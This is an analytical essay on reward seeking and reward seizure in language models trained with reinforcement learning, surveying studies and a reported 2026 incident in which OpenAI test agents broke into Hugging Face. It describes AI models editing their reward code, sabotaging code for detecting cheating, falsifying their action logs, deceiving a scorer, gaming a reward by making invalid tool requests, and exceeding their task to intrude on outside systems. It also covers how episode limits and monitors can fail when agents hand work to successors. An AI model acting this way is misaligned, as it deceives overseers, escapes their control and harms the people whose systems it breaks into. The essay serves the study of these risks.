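People sometimes regard the penalty as a safety measure as well as a way to keep the model fluent. They reason that a model that stays close to what a decent person would write should not do anything terrible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this reasoning fails for very capable agents because the reference model only approximates the people it imitates.

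Suppose a trusted programmer never deletes a failing test. A limited number of observations can't rule out deletion, so a model trained on them assigns it a probability of 1 per cent. By the usual measure of training error, the model is an excellent imitation, only 0.01 nats away from the programmer. A policy that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it, and deletes failing tests 1 per cent of the time. The policy's divergence from the programmer is infinite, because it does something the programmer never would.

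The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which, like AIXI, considers every computable account of how the trusted people behave and favors those with shorter programs. One account is that they always behave normally, and another is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened before, then maximize reward. Both predict the same behavior up to the event, so no amount of past data can count against the second. Its program needs only some extra bits to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy.

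If the extra length is 20 bits, the imitator gives the account a weight of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent can then switch to maximizing reward after the event with a total penalty of no more than about 13.9 nats, however long it continues. The agent incurs almost all of this penalty at the beginning, because once the new behavior has started, the imitator predicts that it will continue.

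More training data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and new events that are easy to describe keep occurring. The first day of next year, for example, takes few words to specify, and no one's behavior on it has been recorded yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

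They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The base model played a student, and a policy trained with PPO played a teacher. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as reward. The researchers limited the teacher's divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply as neutral, a reward of 0.5. Short empty turns also let the teacher fit more rewards into a conversation of 256 tokens. The teacher used most of the nats in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used few, because the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. Another language model compared transcripts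 and, 89 per cent of the time, judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly answer a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The policy could therefore stay within 10 nats of the base model while moving much further from the people whose writing the base model learned to predict.

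This supports part of the theory, namely that a policy can use a small budget to reach a simple behavior that people would not show, and that the total budget matters more than the average per token. The teacher left the rating program alone, so its silence was not reward tampering, let alone reward seizure. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure described in the theorem. They also say that they did not confirm one of the theorem's premises, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

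The same budgets apply to the coding example. Switching completely to an answer with an original probability of one in a million requires log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A budget of 20 nats would let the model give that answer every time, and a budget of 10 nats would let it do so about 76 per cent of the time. A budget that sounds strict may therefore rule out little that the reference model was likely to do.

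Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible account of the trusted people gives it. If one of those accounts is correct and gives zero probability to an action people never take, the reference model does too, and no finite budget can raise that probability. Ordinary language models give almost every token some probability, so the penalty can discourage an action but can't rule it out. The proposed model's probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. This approach is close to the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent and has the same practical drawback: nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic model.

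### When the task and the score come apart

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An intent-aligned model is guided instead by what its developers intend. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, both models give the same answers and receive the same rewards, so training cannot favor either. Training on a wider range of tasks may not help, because a competent reward-seeker would predict the grader correctly on those too.

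The explanations give different predictions once a link in the chain fails. Suppose one test for the date-sorting program expects a wrong answer, or the model discovers that it can write to the file that stores its score:

| What guides the model | A test expects a wrong answer | The model can write to the score file |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user | Writes a correct program and reports the faulty test | Leaves the file alone |
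| A working program | Writes a correct program | Leaves the file alone |
| Passing tests | Writes a program that gives the wrong answer | Leaves the file alone, but might edit the tests |
| The grader's approval | Does whatever it expects the grader to favor | Leaves the file alone, but might mislead the grader |
| A high stored score | Does whatever raises the score | Writes in the highest score |
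| Habits from training | Does what worked on similar tasks | Leaves the file alone unless training reinforced something similar |

A single observation can still be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader prefers a certain style might adopt it because it infers that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that a test has to use cases where the grader's preference conflicts with someone else's. A model might also seek the grader's approval either for its own sake or to avoid changes that would interfere with some other goal, and both motives would produce the same behavior while the model was being graded. One model can also fit more than one row of the table. It might rely on habits of politeness in conversation but reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training.

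Of the six assumptions, pretraining most supports Assumption 1. A language model can describe all five sources of reward, which no chess program or Dreamer agent could do, but it can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what the grader rewards. Assumption 2 remains the most doubtful, because a model that can plan and explain how its reward arises may still not choose its actions based on the reward it expects.

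Assumption 4, that the agent can easily test where its reward comes from, holds for only some links. In a coding task, the model can often run the tests before it submits, so it can easily find out what makes them pass. The stored score usually goes to the training program after the answer is complete, and the model never sees it. The model would then learn nothing, while it acts, from trying to alter the score, though a policy-gradient update could still reinforce the attempt. Each task also tends to end with its own score, so the episode has no later reward for the model to protect.

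## Evidence from language models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

Reports that a language model has cheated can refer to four kinds of behavior, which matter to the reward-seizure argument in different ways. For the date-sorting program, a model might exploit a weak test by printing the expected answers without sorting anything. It might alter the reward process by changing the tests, the grading program or the stored score. It might value reward over the task and so choose the higher score whenever the two conflict. Or it might seize lasting control of whatever produces its score and defend that control against people.

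These behaviors can occur separately. For example, a model can exploit tests out of habit without pursuing a high score as such.

### From flattery to editing reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks whose scoring had increasingly serious flaws. An early task rewarded the model for flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for ticking off a checklist of work it had not done. They then tested the model on a task left out of training, in which it could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A similar model not trained on the series never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

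These edits are reward tampering, and training had never directly reinforced them. They occurred about once in 730 attempts, so a training run that included the last task would soon have sampled and reinforced them, whereas it would never sample a one-in-a-billion action. However, the researchers had made the flaws easy to exploit and arranged them in order of severity. The experiment is good evidence that mild cheating can generalize to worse cheating, but it doesn't show whether the model was seeking a higher score or had only picked up a broad habit of taking shortcuts.

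In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a pretrained model documents or instructions on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

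How far misbehavior spread depended on how the training presented the cheating. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere. The same exploits earned the same rewards with or without permission, so a general desire for reward explains the difference poorly. A better explanation is that the model learned something about what sort of assistant it was, and learned to see itself as a worse one when it cheated against instructions than when it cheated with permission.

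### What changes before a model cheats

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before its cheating becomes visible. They trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on 3,200 competition problems. They rewarded each solution according to the share of tests it passed in an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses. They also ran a complete set of tests, which had no influence on training, to measure whether the solutions worked. The model saw only the problem statements.

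One weakness let a solution return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Another let a solution end the program early. The third involved a configuration file that can change how the testing software behaves, so exploiting it is also a mild form of reward tampering.

By the end of training, 86 per cent of solutions passed the flawed tests, but only 12 per cent passed the complete tests, down from a peak of 49 per cent around step 100. About 65 per cent of solutions were outright cheats, which passed the flawed tests and failed almost all of the complete ones.

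At each stage, the researchers showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether some mechanism would let it pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies. Good answers about correctness became common around step 27, about acceptance around step 47 and about mechanisms around step 103. Sustained cheating began only around step 164.

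The answers also predicted later cheating better than the model's current rate of cheating did. Some versions of the model cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but could answer all three questions well about many cheating solutions. Twenty training steps later, they cheated 37 per cent of the time. Versions that began with a cheating rate of 15 to 30 per cent but answered the questions poorly reached only 25 per cent over the same number of steps.

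The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, it described 82 per cent of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it described 14 per cent as correct and acknowledged that 74 per cent were wrong. A model in this state can tell "the tests pass" from "the program works", and training has made it produce the solutions that pass. This supports the more proximal explanations of reward, but it doesn't establish that the model pursues reward, since a model can act from habit even when it knows why the habit is rewarded.

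A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, developed neither the knowledge nor much of the behavior. It answered all three questions well for only 10 per cent of cheating solutions, and it cheated 8 per cent of the time. The figures rose to 62 and 48 per cent at 7 billion parameters, and to 78 and 65 per cent at 14 billion. The difference between the smallest model and the larger ones resembles that between a chess program and an agent that can represent where its reward comes from, and it fits the role of Assumption 1. But the smallest model may just be too weak at programming to write or explain the cheats. Knowledge was not sufficient for frequent cheating, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score on the questions, 82 per cent, but cheated only 48 per cent of the time.

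Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training without telling the model. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model shifted its cheating to whichever one remained. When only the configuration file still worked, the model used it to cheat in 54 per cent of solutions. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40 to 3 per cent, but the model could still answer the questions roughly as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

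Cheating could have returned quickly because the model had kept its knowledge of the tests and used it again, but it could also have done so because policy gradients strengthen a common behavior faster than a rare one. For a policy that chooses only between cheating and honest work, with a fixed reward difference between them, the average policy-gradient update takes about 7.5 times as long to raise cheating from 0.4 to 25 per cent as from 3 to 25 per cent. Cheating stood at 3 per cent when the flawed tests returned, so a starting rate of 0.4 per cent in the original model would account for the whole difference in speed.

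In a more direct experiment, the researchers identified patterns of activity inside the network that correlated with good answers to the three questions, and removed those patterns. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on tasks without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. This is evidence that the knowledge contributes to the cheating, but the intervention is not a ready-made remedy, because it also reduced partly honest solutions and caused more ordinary failures.

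One problem with the design is that the researchers mention a limited evaluator and ask about loopholes in their questions. A good answer therefore shows that the model can analyze a loophole when prompted, but not that it looks for one unprompted. The study also covers only programming tasks, with three weaknesses that the researchers chose in advance.

### Whose preferences the model follows

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created a model that tried to please its grader. They trained it on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents. Training had never rewarded those behaviors, so the model was acting on a belief about what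 graders favor.

The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The experiment shows that a language model can have an objective directed at its grader. It provides no estimate of how often ordinary training produces one, because the developers gave the model this objective on purpose.

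Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, applied a similar technique to models that nobody had built to please a grader. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers continued training each version on invented articles and textbooks that presented the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a trick.

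They made two copies of each version. In one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the longer way. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the compact style minus the second's, so rates of 80 and 30 per cent would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the leadership's. The comparison cancels out any general preference for one style and any effect of merely reading about it.

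The gap tended to grow from early to late versions, whether the opposing authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. It stayed small when neither of the conflicting authorities was the grader. Reinforcement learning had therefore increased the grader's influence in particular, not the model's obedience in general.

The model gives up nothing by choosing one coding style over another, so its choice is weak evidence about what a model would sacrifice for reward. Højmark and colleagues also ran a test with higher stakes, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had implied that graders reward honesty or completing the task by any means. The early version was much less sensitive to this. The pattern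 was the same in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and this raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. A second model developed a weaker tendency to cheat, and its gap changed far less. The initial gap of 33 points means that the grader already had some influence on gpt-oss-120b before Redwood trained it.

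These results are the best evidence against the view that reward instills only habits. The model first encountered the preferences in documents after reinforcement learning had ended, so it could not have acquired a habit of satisfying them. It must have learned something more general, such as "do what the grader rewards". Højmark and colleagues say the late versions often follow graders over users and developers, which comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the choices in the experiment rarely involved giving up the task altogether.

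In one example, researchers asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

### Reasoning about graders

Models also write about graders when no one has instilled beliefs in them. Højmark and colleagues report such reasoning in the training of several leading models. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Awareness of a grader is a much weaker finding than pursuit of reward, since a student can know that an exam has an examiner and still care about the subject.

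In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train o3 to follow rules against covert misbehavior. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model also reasoned more often about being tested, and this explained part of the improvement. One participant in a later online debate says that o3 continued to exploit tests in ordinary use. OpenAI also accepts that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests.

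It is even harder to discover why a model attends to its grader. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting to avoid retraining. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that the text could support almost any interpretation. The motive matters a great deal for reward seizure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward in its current episode. Such a system has little use for control that lasts beyond the episode. A model that seeks approval to protect a long-term aim would have more use for it.

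### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a piece of secret data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some ran for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

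OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages through shared software, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR with a researcher from Redwood. They posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not lead to the flag. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flags without using the flaws. But they had concluded from the paper that introduced ExploitGym that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, and the agents could have received full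 marks by submitting the flags.

The agents divided this work among themselves. Some tried to replace the target programs with versions they could open using the flaws, while others tried to falsify the records of their own actions or interfere with the grading. METR concludes that the break-in grew out of these projects, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

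OpenAI's technical report describes the motive differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had given the same explanation in July. The difference matters because an agent that steals answers leaves the reward process alone, while one that studies the scorer is preparing to deceive or alter it. According to METR's figures, most agents expressed interest in both, and its investigators found the two hard to separate. The investigators' explanation that agents were studying the scorer is still more persuasive, because many agents already believed their tasks had no solution to steal.

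The two reports also differ on how far the tampering went. METR found at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had created false entries that made one command appear to be another. All the cases it found were small tests of the technique. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The statements may refer to different logs or different attempts.

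METR's evidence has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this did not affect its conclusions except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for such restrictive terms and suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents.

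People involved also disagree about how representative the attack was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. One of the investigators calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Experiments on the scorer

Some of the agents did something similar to the sheet-of-paper experiment. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer. Several agents therefore set up small programs to message the others when the scorer ran. After many failures, one of these programs reported the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The agents had formed a hypothesis about where their score came from and arranged a test of it, as Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 together predict. Their main hypothesis was wrong, but it was reasonable for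 anyone who had read the paper.

However, they did not act as the argument's ideal agent would. A faulty program could ruin the agent's own score, and the agent would never see the result. An agent that cared only about its own reward in the current episode would have had no reason to take that risk. Many of the volunteers believed their own score was already lost because they had seen the flag too early, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Still, METR found that some agents wrote in their reasoning about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and found no sign that agents tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

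Cohen predicted that AI guards would change sides if a stronger AI offered them reward. These agents were not guards, but of 533 already active on the message board, over 90 per cent joined the attack without being offered anything. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent declined to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. A reviewer with no part in the task might be more dependable. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the separate model it uses to review risky actions in one of its products would have flagged most of the dangerous steps.

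The evidence for each of the four kinds of behavior is as follows:

| Evidence | Exploiting a weak test | Altering the reward process | Valuing reward over the task | Seizing lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Yes | Yes, rarely, in a copy of the reward code | Unclear | No opportunity |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Yes | Sabotaged code for detecting cheating | Unclear | No opportunity |
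| Marks and colleagues | Yes, by design | No | Yes, by design | No opportunity |
| Beigi and colleagues | Yes | In a mild form | Unclear | No opportunity |
| Højmark and colleagues | Not the subject | No | Often followed the grader over users and developers | No opportunity |
| Hugging Face incident | Found a way to produce flags | Attempted, with small successes | Sought a pass by deception, but some risked their own scores | Temporary control of outside systems |

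### Persistence, habit and provocation

Persistence is one explanation for the incident that doesn't involve a desire for reward. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task, and that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. The ratio may be this high partly because agents with solvable tasks often finish before they find the board. It also fits the earlier analysis of pass-or-fail rewards, in which the pressure to tamper comes from tasks that a model can't complete honestly.

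Persistence explains why the agents kept searching, but it does not by itself explain the disguise. A worker determined to complete the task as given would want to use the flaw, while these agents wanted only to appear to have used it. They may have treated "get a passing score" as the real task, especially since they had been told that any other approach would be failed. Of the five possible sources of reward in a coding task, the grader's approval fits their behavior much better than a working solution does. Their behavior does not show whether they valued approval for itself or thought it was what they had been asked to get.

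Learned habit explains a good deal more. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original, received a positive reward, and became more likely to do such things again. In another task, an agent needed to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for it. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI's review found that both cheating and unauthorized probing increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also unknowingly reinforced agents' exchange of messages through improvised channels during training.

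Turner's account of reward, in which training strengthens whatever the agents did before a reward arrived, predicts this pattern. But habit alone does not easily explain why agents spent days on a scorer they knew only from a paper. They had to work out what it would penalize and design their deceptions to suit it. Such reasoning may also be a habit that reward has strengthened, which Turner now accepts can happen in a pretrained model. If so, the habit of reasoning about reward differs little from the pursuit of reward.

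The setting may also have provoked the behavior. In ExploitGym, agents try to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, attacks on surrounding infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. An agent that would do anything for reward should be harder to redirect. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest another interpretation: a model that follows its grader may treat such instructions as information about what the grader will punish. The improvement would then last only while the model believed someone was grading it on restraint.

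An even stronger objection to the laboratory studies is that the researchers provoked the behavior they observed. Denison and colleagues designed a path toward tampering, MacDiarmid and colleagues described the cheats to the model in advance, and Marks and colleagues trained the objective into the model directly, but Beigi and colleagues left their model to find the weaknesses by itself. The evidence from the o3 versions is the hardest to dismiss on this ground, because their sensitivity to graders grew during a training run that nobody had designed to produce it.

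### Why nobody has observed lasting control

The agents in the Hugging Face incident took control of a great deal, including parts of another company's infrastructure and some of OpenAI's. They used it to look for information and to help one another cheat. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, the remaining agents whose reasoning METR quotes noted that their access had stopped working, and some decided to wait. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the most important coordinators had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. Agents also compromised more of OpenAI's systems after the period METR examined.

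A simpler reason the agents never tried to take permanent control of the scorer is that they had nothing to gain from it. Each agent could earn only one score, and its run ended when it submitted an answer. With no later rewards to protect, even a perfect reward maximizer would have had no reason to keep control of the scorer after passing.

The agents did extend their plans beyond their own runs in another way, by passing work to successors. The one that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed the work of hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments whose results only their successors could use. A group that passes on its work can pursue an aim for much longer than any of its members can, so limiting each agent to a short episode is a less reliable safeguard when agents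 can communicate.

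## Frozen policies and agents that keep receiving reward

Publicly released systems work under more varied conditions than the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which could each earn only one score. Some released systems never receive another reward, while others produce data that trains their successors within hours. Whether a system would benefit from controlling the reward process depends on what reward still exists, whether the system can affect it, and how far into the future the system values reward.

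### Four arrangements after release

A frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, may receive no feedback on its outputs. For example, a translation model can translate a text without receiving any sign of whether the reader liked the result. Another frozen policy may receive scores or praise in its context, as when a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was perfect. Such signals can change what the policy does next, as they did for the recurrent networks on bandits, but they don't change its weights.

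Developers can also collect data from use, turn it into rewards and retrain the model from time to time. The weights stay fixed between retrainings, so the reward for an action affects only later versions. In an agent that updates continuously, each new reward changes the weights that determine its next actions. Researchers call this continual learning when it goes on throughout a system's working life.

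| Arrangement | Reward after release | Can the agent affect it? | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no feedback | None | No | Whatever habits or aims training left behind |
| Frozen, with scores or praise in context | Numbers or words that the policy observes | Yes, through the person or display they come from | Until the conversation ends or the memory is cleared |
| Periodic retraining on data from use | Scores that developers compute from records of use | Yes, through users, records and scoring code | From the action until the last event that counts toward its score |
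| Continuous updating | Scores that change the weights as they arrive | Yes, through whatever produces them | Set by the discount factor or episode, and possibly very long |

One system can fit several rows. For example, a chatbot can respond to praise during a conversation that its developer later uses for training. The developer may decide this months afterwards, so the information available to the model and its user during a conversation doesn't always show whether it will produce a reward.

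### When no reward arrives

A critic can argue that the reward-seizure argument does not apply to a frozen policy that receives no feedback. Such a policy cannot run the sheet-of-paper experiment and has no future rewards to defend.

Fin, an interviewer on Hear This Idea, describes a stronger view, that policies don't receive reward even in training. On this view, training is more like breeding from the best dog in each litter than like giving a dog treats. The dogs don't learn to want treats because they never get any.

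The objection is correct about the argument's central steps, but it does not show that a frozen policy will ignore reward, because training may have left the policy with an aim that persists after the rewards stop. The o3 versions that followed their graders' supposed preferences are evidence of this. Højmark and colleagues tested these models without training them, so no choice the models made could bring them a training reward. The researchers warn that even a model trained with a perfect grader could generalize badly where grading is absent or has no influence.

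Redwood Research considers it an open question how a reward-seeking model would act when it believes no reward is available. It might act as if it were still in training. Redwood distinguishes models that always do this, whatever the evidence, from models that give reward less weight as they become more confident that they have been deployed.

Suppose a coding model can cheat on a test. Cheating gains it 1 unit of reward if it is in training. Whether or not it is in training, cheating also loses it 0.1 units of something else it values, such as programs that work. If the model weighs reward by its probability, it cheats only when it thinks the chance of being in training is above 10 per cent. A model that always acts as if it is in training cheats every time, even on a customer's computer where it is 99 per cent sure that it is not.

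Training may favor a model that always assumes it is in training, because a model that stops seeking reward whenever it believes it is in real use will sometimes be wrong during training and lose reward. This pressure is weak if nothing in training looks as convincingly real as actual use. A model that stops seeking reward in real use acts more on its other motives, which could make it either more helpful or more dangerous than it was in training.

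A frozen policy might also expect retraining. If its conversations could become training data, pleasing a possible grader affects what later versions will be like. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post by members of Højmark's team, considers it more likely that current models want approval for its own sake than that they are protecting another goal. The post suggests that such a model might learn "the grader wants alignment and I want to please the grader", which may not carry over to tasks without a clear grader. The model might also learn a separate rule for each kind of setting, so training it to behave well in one would have little effect in another.

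None of these possibilities is reward seizure as the 2022 argument describes it. A model that wrongly assumes it is in training may exploit a customer's tests, but it has no real score to seize and protect. The concern about a frozen policy is therefore mostly that it will behave badly in pursuing an aim it learned in training. Reward seizure in the full sense becomes possible again if developers use the deployment data for training.

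Cohen's view that agents will be of limited value if they receive no reward during use applies to tasks whose goal becomes clear only along the way. A frozen chatbot can partly get around this problem by asking the user questions, so it may need no training reward for many such tasks. But the company behind the code editor Cursor ran into a version of this problem. Its engineers could simulate a programmer's computer well but not the programmer, so they began to train on what real users did.

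### Products trained on live feedback

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it with policy gradients on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

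0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy with the highest reward therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Policy-gradient updates need data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain noted in September 2025 that most other language model providers released a new model only every few months.

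Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. At that volume, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would occur about once every two and a half days. The argument that training never samples rare actions is therefore weaker for a widely used product than for a laboratory run of a hundred million steps. A single example among tens of millions would still change the weights very little unless its reward were enormous. Tab is also a poor candidate for reward seizure because it can only propose edits.

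Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more, including reading files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a test with users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These modest gains support only a mild version of Cohen's claim about the value of rewarding an agent while it is in use.

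Composer also exploited flaws in its reward. The training program originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30 per cent. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example has no effect on training. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and invalid requests become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

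By the broad definition this is reward tampering, because the agent's output determined whether the reward process counted the attempt. The arithmetic shows that a habit is enough to explain the behavior, so the agent need not have represented its reward. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of its responses that included edits fell steeply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

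Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt is in effect a bug report. This argument works well for failures as visible as broken requests, but less well for behavior that users don't notice. An agent could improve the company's figures by making its mistakes harder to find, which would reduce dissatisfied messages, or by writing code that is awkward to remove, which would make its edits last longer.

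Composer therefore still receives a reward after release that its actions can affect, but only over a short period, because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and get feedback on complete results every few hours or less often.

The five-hour cycle also lets people test each version before users receive it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a software framework with a faster loop. A coding assistant's users accept or reject its suggestions, the training program updates the model immediately, and the new weights go back to the assistant to collect more feedback. The updated model is compared with the original after this online training. In a loop like this, a successful form of tampering could become more common before anyone tested for it.

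### Discounting and episode boundaries

How long an agent can afford to spend on seizing its reward depends on its horizon. With the rewards from the AIXI example, 0.7 per step for ordinary work and 1 for control of the signal, suppose that seizing control always succeeds but takes T steps without reward. With a discount factor γ, seizure is worth more than work if

γ^T > 0.7

With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step per second, seizure is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 35 seconds. The limit is about six minutes at 0.999 and about an hour at 0.9999. If each step lasted a day, the limit at 0.999 would be almost a year.

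An agent that could prepare a takeover without losing any reward from its work would not face this limit. Discounting makes a distant gain smaller but never zero, and a slightly higher discount factor can restore an incentive that had practically vanished. If control begins a day from now, at one step per second, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the gain to about 10^(−376), which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. At 0.9999, the gain is still worth about half a unit of reward today.

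Episode boundaries work differently, because rewards after the boundary don't count at all. In a 60-minute episode, with the same rewards as before and no discounting, seizing control increases total reward only if it takes less than 18 minutes. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent could take over the world to improve its next hour of reward. He is more nervous about extending the horizon step by step. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues included this short-sightedness, usually called myopia, among the proposed remedies they had concerns about.

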